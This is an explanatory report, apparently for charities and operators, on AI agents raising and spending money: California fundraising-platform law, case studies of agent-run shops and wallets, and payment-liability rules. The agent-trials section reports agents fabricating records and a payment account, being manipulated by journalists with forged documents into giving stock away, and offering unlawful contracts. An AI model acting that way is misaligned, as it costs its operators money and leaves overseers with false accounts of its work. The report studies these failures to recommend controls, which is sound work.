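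A platform's deadline for paying a charity depends on whether the charity consented to the use of its name. If a Californian gave $15 to the AI Village's appeal on 10 April 2026, Every.org had until 30 May to pay MSF with its consent, and until 14 June without it. Platforms that charities rent for their own fundraising have only five business days. Some platforms pay the money to the person who organised the appeal, who must send it on within ten business days or register with the state as a trustee. An agent can easily meet the ten-business-day deadline, though its operator should check that the money arrived.

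The rule on "good standing" has caused the most trouble. A platform can collect only for charities that have kept their tax exemption and that the attorney general has not barred from fundraising. Wu (2026) reports in *California Amended Key Fundraising Platform Rules* that thousands of charities suddenly lost online donations when the rule took effect in 2023, many of them over minor filing problems that took months to fix. Cutting off donations over such problems did little to protect donors.

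In September 2026, California's governor signed AB 2221, an amendment that will end the requirement for platforms to check whether the Internal Revenue Service has revoked a charity's tax exemption. Platforms must still check the charity's status with California's tax board and attorney general. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California AB 2221* (2026), the change may not take effect until January 2027. After that, a platform listing will be weaker evidence of a charity's federal tax status, so an agent choosing a charity should look up that status itself.

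### GoFundMe's 1.4 million pages

In October 2025 GoFundMe created donation pages for 1.4 million American charities without asking them. State Attorneys General and charitable regulators from 21 states (2026) objected in a public letter to the company the following March. Relying on press reports, they wrote that many pages had the wrong names, logos or charitable purposes. Some did not make clear that the gift went to the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, an intermediary charity that has the final say over where the money goes.

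They also pointed to a default "tip" of about 16.5% for GoFundMe. A donor who left the tip in place on a $100 gift would have paid $116.50. The local news site Oakland Voices reported in *States scrutinize GoFundMe over unauthorized donation pages* (2026) that GoFundMe also charges 2.2% plus 30 cents per donation. That fee would take $2.50 from the $100.

If the press reports were accurate, GoFundMe would have had trouble relying on AB 488's exception for such pages in California. It could build them from public records, but the statute does not list logos among the details a platform may use without consent, and a page that looks as if the charity runs it hardly makes the lack of consent conspicuous. Many other states require written consent before a third party raises money in a charity's name.

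The states demanded that GoFundMe reply within 14 days with proof that it had removed the pages and that, as the states understood, it now obtained consent first. A week after the letter, Alaska sued GoFundMe, JustGiving, PayPal and three other platforms over similar pages, according to The NonProfit Times' *Alaska Sues 6 Crowdsourcing Fundraising Platforms* (2026). Alaska's statute requires consent, so a notice like the one on the agents' JustGiving page may not be a defence there.

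Charities have good reason to object even when every dollar reaches them. *Donors Want Giving Platforms To Be Accurate, Transparent, Consent Of Charities* (The NonProfit Times, 2026) reports that 48% of surveyed giving-platform users assumed that charities were responsible for creating and managing their donation pages. Those donors would naturally blame the charity for a wrong description or an unexpected tip. The National Council of Nonprofits responded in June with guidelines that call for charities' consent and control. More than 50 state and regional associations endorsed the guidelines.

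### An agent that builds its own donation page

An agent with a web browser and a coding tool can build a donation page in minutes. If the page only describes the cause and links to Every.org, the operator could reasonably argue that Every.org is the platform and the page is an advertisement for an appeal there. A strict reading of the statute could still cover the page, because it is a website that names a charity to receive donations. A regulator would have little reason to pursue the operator on this basis while the money stayed with a registered platform.

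If the page instead has its own checkout and the gifts arrive in the operator's account, the operator appears to be running a fundraising platform. Most of a platform's duties need a person at some point.

| Duty under AB 488 | What the agent could do | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Register before the first appeal | Fill in the form | Sign under oath and pay $625 |
| Check the charity's good standing | Read the state's list, updated twice a month | Make sure that a bad result stops the appeal |
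| Get consent, or disclose that there is none | Draft the request and the notice | Read the charity's reply |
| Keep gifts separate | Record each gift | Open a separate account |
| Send a tax receipt within five business days | Send it | Get the charity's authorisation if donors give to the charity directly |
| Pay the charity on time | Start the transfer | Confirm that it arrived |
| Report to the state by 15 July each year | Prepare the figures | Sign under oath |

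The registration fee alone would have exceeded the $510 that the AI Village raised in 2026. For a small appeal, using an existing platform is far cheaper than complying independently, and it also prevents the agent from accessing the gifts. If an operator builds a separate checkout for a $500 appeal, donors would do well to ask whether the operator is unaware of the rules or has a reason for wanting to handle the money.

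The exception to the consent rule is also a poor fit for agents. It allows a list of facts from public filings, but an agent raising money has reason to add the charity's logo, a photograph and a moving story about a patient. These make the page more persuasive, but each one makes the exception harder to claim. An agent has more freedom on an established platform, because the law allows for people who raise money there writing their own text and requires the platform to warn donors that the charity has not approved it.

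A company that sells such agents may fall outside the platform rules. If it is paid to solicit by telephone, or offers something of value in return for a donation, the statute treats it only as a commercial fundraiser. A firm that charged a fee to run an agent like Zosia, which rewarded donors with horoscopes for their dogs, would therefore have to meet the heavier requirements for commercial fundraisers, including the $25,000 bond.

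### How Flipcause lost $29 million

Donations can fail to reach a charity even when no AI is involved. Flipcause, a company in Oakland, California, rented donation pages and other software to small nonprofits, collected donations for them and then passed the money on. Oakland Voices found that payments were arriving late by the end of 2024. A year later the company was bankrupt and owed about $29 million to more than 3,200 organisations.

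The warnings came late and showed only a fraction of the loss. On 14 November 2025 California ordered Flipcause to stop operating, and the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations* (2025) named 14 nonprofits that were waiting for money. Their claims add up to about $615,000, roughly a fiftieth of what Flipcause turned out to owe. Flipcause was also not properly registered under AB 488. The state sought penalties of up to $70,000, which could hardly have deterred a company with a shortfall that large.

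Stripe, which processed Flipcause's payments, then told the company on 2 December that it was reviewing the account, and cut off service two days later. It also froze $1.145 million in a reserve until the end of February, according to Oakland Voices' *Flipcause press release downplays bankruptcy, millions owed to nonprofits* (2025). The freeze stopped new gifts from going into a failing company, but it also held back money that charities were waiting for, and the reserve covered only about 4% of the debt. Flipcause filed for bankruptcy on 19 December and asked the court to make Stripe release the funds, but Stripe objected.

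When a company goes bankrupt, money it holds on trust for charities generally does not belong to it, so the charities can claim that money ahead of ordinary creditors. But they usually have to trace their gifts into the money that is left, which is very hard if the company has mixed them with its own money and paid its bills from the same account. That difficulty is the practical reason for AB 488's rule on separate accounts. Flipcause's bankruptcy filing listed the nonprofits as unsecured creditors, who are normally among the last to be paid.

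California tried to avoid the tracing problem by arguing that Flipcause's mismanagement and refusal to account for charitable assets made it more likely that "all remaining funds are charitable assets" (Bloomberg Law, *Fundraising Platform Flipcause Needs Trustee, California AG Says*, 2026). In January the company agreed to let an independent trustee take over the bankruptcy case, and the judge ordered the appointment. A trustee can stop further losses and look for missing money, but cannot pay out money that no longer exists.

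The charities could have caught this sooner with simple software. The regulations require a platform like Flipcause to send on each gift within five business days, so a program that compared the list of donations with the charity's bank account every morning would have flagged a missing gift on the sixth. By the time of the state's order, some of the nonprofits had been asking for their money for more than 60 days, and more gifts were presumably coming in through their donation pages during that time.

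### Accepting cryptocurrency from an agent

Cryptocurrency lets an agent bypass the bank and the platform, so the charity has to do the checks they would have done. Britain's Fundraising Regulator published a guide to crypto donations on 16 October 2026. According to Civil Society's *Charities must understand risks before taking crypto donations, report warns* (2026), the guide advises trustees to decide whether to accept crypto before anyone offers it, put their risk assessment in writing and keep records of each donation. Trustees remain responsible for the checks even if they use an outside company to receive the money.

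Suppose an agent uses its own wallet to collect the equivalent of £1,000 from 60 people, then sends the total to the hospice in Leeds. The hospice sees one payment from one address. The blockchain may show the 60 addresses that paid in, but not who owns them. The guide warns that anonymous gifts raise the risk of accepting money linked to fraud or sanctions evasion. The hospice should ask the operator who the donors were and what the agent told them. If nobody answers, it has very little to justify keeping the money.

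Winyard advises charities to be ready to accept, refuse or return an unexpected crypto gift. If the hospice returned this one, the £1,000 would go back to the agent and might never reach the 60 people who gave it. Accepting it would bring in less than an ordinary appeal, because crypto gifts do not qualify for Gift Aid. Eligible UK taxpayers giving the same £1,000 by card would have raised £1,250. The hospice could avoid both problems by stating on its website that it does not accept crypto collected from other people and giving the address of its ordinary donation page, which an agent can share just as easily.

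## How agents have handled real budgets and wallets

The best evidence of how agents spend money comes from shops, a café, an office marketplace and a crypto wallet. None of them belonged to a charity, but a food bank that gave an agent a payment card could expect the same mistakes. An agent may act on something false, pay or charge the wrong amount, give in to pressure, or break a rule it doesn't know. These mistakes need different controls. For example, a limit of £40 per payment would keep a wrong payment small but would not stop the agent from agreeing to an unlawful contract for £30.

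### Claude's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. It also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, which could not email anyone outside the experiment.

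Claudius lost money. Anthropic charted the decline without stating a total, and the steepest fall came from tungsten cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for one and others followed, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also missed easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

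The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* described in December 2025. Claudius opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Among many other changes, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also create payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay anyone itself, so it had to ask a human before each purchase.

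Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. This made prices higher and waits longer, but the quotes became realistic. Better instructions reduced the unwise discounts. Some of the profit may also have come from the customers, who were Anthropic staff, getting tired of haggling. Nobody tested the changes separately, so it is hard to tell how much the newer models contributed. Operators can still adopt the inventory system and the research procedure, since both are cheap.

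The least successful change was adding an AI manager, "Seymour Cash", to set Claudius's sales targets and approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale rather than part of it, as a discount would. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so requiring Seymour's approval added little protection.

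### Acting on false facts

In the first phase, customers paid through Venmo, an American payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. If a stranger had owned an account by that name, the customers would have paid the stranger. In a charity appeal, the same error could divert donations until someone compared the agent's messages with the bank statement. The payment links used in the second phase are a good remedy if ordinary software fills in the account and the agent can't edit it.

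Claudius also invented an explanation for its own behaviour. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. An auditor with only those notes would have had no reason to doubt this explanation.

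Newer agents still keep false records. Before a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived barely in time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent is really good at a single task but struggles with a hundred in parallel. An agent with this weakness is a poor fit for a charity's Christmas appeal, when most of the year's requests may arrive together.

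Agents' records can contain errors even when no outsiders are involved. In one message to Claudius, Seymour put the shop's revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. The $63.55 error, which a spreadsheet would have avoided, did no harm in a pep talk.

Agents also held false beliefs about the physical world. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's account of what followed. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see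 them. Staff could have caught both the egg and tomato mistakes by glancing at the orders before they went out.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The largest mistake in an amount was by Lobstar Wilde, an agent that OpenAI employee Nik Pash ran on OpenClaw. In February 2026, Pash gave it a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he told it to make no mistakes on its way to $1 million. Pash's own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, says he told it to be itself and have fun.

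Strangers then created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value comes mostly from jokes and publicity, in the agent's name. They gave its wallet 5% of all the tokens and a fee from every trade. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens, sent them to people who begged from it on Twitter, and mocked those people in public.

On 22 February one of these people asked for 4 SOL, about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of roughly 52.4 million tokens. ForkLog valued them at about $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put them at $441,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000, because such a large sale drove the price down. Pash would also have driven the price down by selling them all at once, so $40,000 is probably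 a better measure of the loss.

Pash traced the mistake to a crash. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the agent's session unusable, and he had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, but they did not mention the gift of tokens, which the agent knew about only from the lost conversation. Pash had it read its old messages, and it learned again that it gave tokens away, but not how many it owned. It then bought about $300 worth for the man with the sick uncle. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them.

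An X user cited by ForkLog suggested instead that the agent had misplaced a decimal point and sent a thousand times the 52,439 tokens it intended. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* repeated those two amounts. Pash's account explains why the agent sent its whole balance, which a decimal error would have matched only by coincidence. The decimal theory does roughly fit the value of the holding, which was about 800 to 1,400 times what the man had asked for, depending on the valuation.

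Pash, unlike outsiders, could also examine the agent's logs, but he was not a neutral witness. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention did bring the wallet more fees. By the end of the weekend, the wallet held over $300,000, six times what he had put in.

Several ordinary controls would have stopped the transfer. The simplest is a limit of, say, $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet software. Since the price of a new token is unstable, a limit based on the balance might work better. If the limit were 1% of the balance, the agent could have sent at most about 524,000 tokens, worth no more than $4,500 even at Pash's valuation. Pash could also have kept the gift in a second wallet without giving the agent the keys, or blocked payments after the crash until he had checked what the wallet held.

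Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction. This would also have worked, but only if the agent had remembered to do it, and the problem began with something the agent had forgotten. Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone reversed the transfer, which is a separate question from whether the recipient had a legal duty to return the tokens.

### Small losses that nobody notices

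An agent that overpays by two dollars attracts much less attention, even if it does so on every purchase. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents interviewed their owners beforehand and then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking for approval. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic said it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

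The permissions could be very precise. One employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself, and it spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls. The purchase was silly but within her instructions. The agent for the man with two snowboards also followed its instructions, but the result was worse because a ten-minute interview had not established what he owned.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

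The employees barely noticed a difference between the two models' deals. They rated them as equally fair, and of the 28 who had used Haiku in one version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Nobody lost real money through Haiku, since the market that counted used only Opus. But a charity shop that sold donated goods through a cheap agent could lose a few dollars on each item and never receive a complaint. To detect such losses, it would have to compare prices, for example by having a volunteer or a better model price every twentieth item.

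Telling agents to bargain hard did not help. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Telling a weak agent to bargain hard is therefore a poor substitute for using a better model or setting a sensible minimum price.

### Giving in to pressure

Claudius was easy to talk into a bad deal. In the first phase, it gave discount codes to people who asked and let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. When a customer questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up "99%" of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

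*The Wall Street Journal* ran a harder test in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. In an article that To Vima republished, the *Journal*'s Joanna Stern describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to outwit Claudius, the AI agent running a vending machine there. Claudius ran on the older Sonnet 3.7 at first. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. When a colleague then cited a company rule he had invented and told it to stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero.

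The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The *Journal*'s headline, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, put the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The figures may differ because the staff returned the PlayStation.

For the second part of the trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version refused to cut prices for a while. Then the reporter behind the Soviet episode produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

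Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversations might have made Claudius lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it offers the public. The journalists' success shows that an AI manager offers little protection if it gets its information from the agent it manages. It doesn't show how often ordinary customers would succeed, because the journalists were trying to break the system. A checkout program that refused any price below cost, unless a person entered a password, would have kept prices up regardless of what either agent decided.

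Vendo did better against *Fortune*'s journalists. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. This is encouraging, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have refused because of the items without doubting the letter. A forged invoice for an ordinary purchase, such as 200 chairs, would have been a better test of whether it could spot a fake.

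### Rules the agents did not know

In Project Vend's second phase, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed him $60. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

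Claudius made a similar mistake when an employee reported shoplifting. It offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When another employee pointed out both problems, it backed down and said Seymour would have had to approve the job anyway.

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, offered to lend money to an employee and nearly broke labour laws, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* Agents can also cope with demanding rules. Petersson said the Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. However, inspectors check requirements that the law lists for every employer, and few shopkeepers would think to look for special laws on particular goods, such as onions.

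A spending limit would hardly have helped with the onions or the security officer, because the sums were small. In both cases a colleague happened to be reading the chat and noticed the mistake. A more dependable control is to require a person's approval for certain kinds of transaction, such as hiring, lending and any contract for a future date, whatever the amount. A charity should also require approval before asking for money in a new state, since even a $20 appeal may require registration there.

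### What the trials cost and who paid

Andon Labs has risked the most on a single shop. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to make a profit. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and signed the three-year lease themselves, at $7,500 a month. The lease commits the company to $270,000, almost three times Luna's budget.

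By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna kept ordering candles and had little that people wanted to buy. The $40,000 drop looks too small to be the full cost of running the shop. Five months' rent was $37,500, and the two full-time workers would have earned more than $30,000 between them even at the city's minimum wage. Unless sales were much better than visitors' descriptions suggest, Andon Labs was probably paying some of the bills with other money.

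Some of the shop's losses had nothing to do with AI. In August, Luna fired a worker for arriving late, leaving the shop unattended and charging snacks to the store's credit card. Profit was also only part of the shop's purpose. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls it part store and part social experiment, and a company that wants to learn from an agent's mistakes has a reason to let it keep making them.

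Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Petersson told *Fortune* that his company's businesses have no human decision-makers. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. These accounts may all be accurate if people approve decisions without examining them. In that case, whoever approves the tenth order of candles can be held accountable for it despite having done nothing to prevent it.

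| Trial | Budget | Approval of spending | Loss | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | A starting balance | None for prices and discounts; Andon Labs supplied the goods | Net loss, with no total stated | The organisers |
| Project Vend, second phase | The shop's takings and stock | A human, before each purchase | Few loss-making weeks by the end | The organisers |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Stock and purchases for one machine | An AI manager, in the second part | More than $1,000 at one point | Presumably the organisers |
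| Lobstar Wilde | $50,000, plus tokens from strangers | None | $250,000 to $450,000 on paper; about $40,000 when sold | Pash, though later fees more than made up for it |
| Project Deal | $100 per person | None after the interview | One unneeded snowboard | The employee who got it |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | People, perhaps only as a formality | $40,000 in five months | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | More than $21,000 | None, according to Andon Labs | Most of the budget by mid-May, against sales of about $5,700 | Andon Labs |

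Trading has been no safer for agents than running shops. ForkLog reports that Kevin Xu, the head of Alpha AI, gave an agent running on Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, access to an investment portfolio and told it to make $1 million. The agent used 25 strategies, wrote more than 3,000 reports and lost all the money. A rule that stopped trading after a 20% loss would have been more useful to Xu than all the reports.

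In nearly every case, the people who lost money had chosen to run the experiment and could afford the loss. Andon Labs also employed its workers directly and guaranteed their pay, so they would not lose wages if an agent did badly. Other operators may be less careful. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of its software that lets anyone hand a business to agents with access to email, a phone and a bank account. If a small charity signs up and its agent buys things the charity doesn't need, the charity will lose money that donors gave for other purposes.

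## When a payment by an agent is authorised

A donor in Ohio gives an AI agent a card and tells it to "give up to $50 a month to a food charity". The next card statement shows a gift of $500. Whether the donor gets the money back depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised, meaning the account holder consented to it. Account holders generally bear the loss from payments they authorised, while banks and merchants bear most of the loss from unauthorised ones.

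Banks also use the word in a narrower sense. A card issuer "authorises" a charge at checkout by confirming that the card is valid and the money is available. The $500 gift could easily pass that check even if the donor had not agreed to it.

Disputes about consent involve three separate questions: whether the account holder gave the agent authority to pay, whether this payment fell within that authority, and whether anybody can prove it. Here the donor clearly gave the agent authority and the $500 payment clearly exceeded it, but the only proof may be a chat log that the bank has never seen. If the agent had instead given $50 to a charity that teaches children to cook, even a perfect log would not settle whether that is a food charity.

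The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for American retail banks, calls consent to an agent's payment "prospective and conditional". The donor agrees in advance to a kind of payment, and the agent later decides whether a particular payment fits. Most payment law dates from a time when the same person made both decisions.

### Whose act the payment is

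American law has long allowed software to make a contract for someone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions.

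Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can prove this, such as evidence that a fingerprint check worked. The official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, so its acts count as the user's own. A donor therefore can't escape a pledge just because software sent it. The drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the law.

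Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited. A donor who types 500 instead of 50 to a charity's chatbot could use this rule if the chatbot never asked for confirmation. The rule would not help a donor whose own agent added the extra zero, because it covers only errors made by individuals.

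Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so that depends on state law.

UETA covers business, commercial and governmental dealings, and E-SIGN adds consumer ones. A court could reasonably find that a donation is none of these and apply the ordinary law of agency and mistake. In any case, both statutes mainly concern whether the donor is bound to the charity. The payment rules determine whether the bank must refund the donor.

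### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic payments from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, it caps a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers at $50 if they report the transfers within two days of discovering them, and at $500 if they report later but within 60 days. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

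Under the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". For example, a woman who lends her brother a debit card for $50 of groceries bears the whole loss if he spends $500.

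It is unclear whether the exclusion covers an AI agent. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The donor could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because no "person" received the card.

The main rule also uses the word "person", which weakens this argument. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, the natural conclusion is that the donor made the payment with a tool, so the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the donor would lose the protection too.

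The bank could also argue that the donor gave the card to the company running the agent by typing the card number into the company's product. The company is an organisation and so counts as a person. The donor could reply that nobody thinks they have lent their card to the maker of a web browser that stores the number. That is a good reply, but it implies that the donor made the payment. On either reading, the donor probably bears the full $500.

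Lawyers disagree about the likely result. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the regulation presumes that a transfer is authorised once a consumer has supplied credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability. A bank would lose a case like this one only if a court treated the agent as separate enough from the donor to act without authority, but not as someone to whom the donor gave the card. That is a strained reading of the text, although a court might find it attractive because the bank can absorb a loss more easily than the donor. Until a court or regulator decides, consumers should assume that they would bear the loss.

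The donor's position is much better if a thief takes over the agent and uses the card. The thief is a person, the donor never gave the thief the card, and the commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when the person making them obtained the card through fraud or robbery.

Charities get even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that consumers hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a food bank's agent overspends on the food bank's debit card, the contract with the bank and the card network's rules largely determine who pays.

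### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove that a disputed use was authorised. The limit also covers business cards, though an issuer can agree on different terms with an organisation that has cards for ten or more employees. A small charity is therefore somewhat safer giving its agent a credit card than a debit card.

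The limit doesn't apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority arises when an account holder's conduct gives someone else good reason to believe that the agent may act. A charity that receives the right name, address and card number has no reason to suspect that the account holder set a $50 limit in a private chat. Mondaq calls the test broad and says it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The official commentary also makes cardholders liable when someone they lent the card to uses it in ways they didn't allow, much as Regulation E does.

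A payment is unauthorised only if the cardholder also received no benefit from it. In a Connecticut case cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account could not claim unauthorised use. A bank would have a weak argument that a tax deduction is a similar benefit, because a donor who saved $110 in tax on the $500 gift would still be $390 worse off.

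Credit card holders also have a right to dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This helps the owner of an agent that buys the wrong shoes, if the owner refuses them. A donation does not buy goods or services, so the owner of an agent that gives to the wrong charity may have no such right. The big card networks also promise cardholders zero liability, but only for unauthorised transactions, so it still matters whether the agent's payment was authorised. The owner will usually do best to explain the mistake to the charity and ask for a refund.

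### The British rules

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments including it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to bear £35 of a loss from a lost or stolen card, but can be liable for the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, were grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules on keeping the card and its credentials safe. Charities with an annual income under £1 million get similar protection.

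Under the British rules, a bank's record that someone used the customer's card or app does not necessarily prove consent. This makes the rules more favourable to the donor than Regulation E, at least as written. However, if the bank and customer have agreed that a passcode counts as consent, and the customer gives the agent the passcode, the bank can argue both that it received consent and that the customer broke the account's terms.

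Security checks create a similar problem. British and EU rules require payment firms to apply strong customer authentication when a user starts an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). This normally means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. To pay without waiting for its owner's fingerprint, an agent would have to pass the check itself, which probably means holding credentials that the owner promised not to share.

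Officials acknowledged these difficulties in 2026. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) promised in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) to consider whether payments by agents require new rules. In July, the Treasury conceded that the regulations "may not fully facilitate" agents and opened a consultation, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026).

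In a speech quoted in the same article, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that a human agent who exceeds their instructions normally becomes responsible, but an AI agent has no legal personality. He asked whether an AI agent was "more a tool of the principal rather than strictly an agent", where the principal is the person it acts for. If so, the principal would be fully liable for whatever the agent did. UETA's comments had treated programs as tools 25 years earlier, when the programs could do far less damage.

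Also in July, a review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills recommended letting consumers give agents authority that is, in the words of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, "bounded, revocable, verifiable". By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's November guidance asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. The FCA also asks firms to work out how to recognise an agent and find out what its owner has allowed it to do. The guidance leaves much of the decision to each firm and does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limit.

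### One instruction, four ways to pay

The agent can fail to carry out the donor's instruction in at least three ways. It may give $500, give $50 to an animal shelter, or give $50 to an impostor who has copied a food bank's website. The table shows who would probably bear each loss if the recipient refused a refund. The direct debit row assumes a British donor and the same amounts in pounds.

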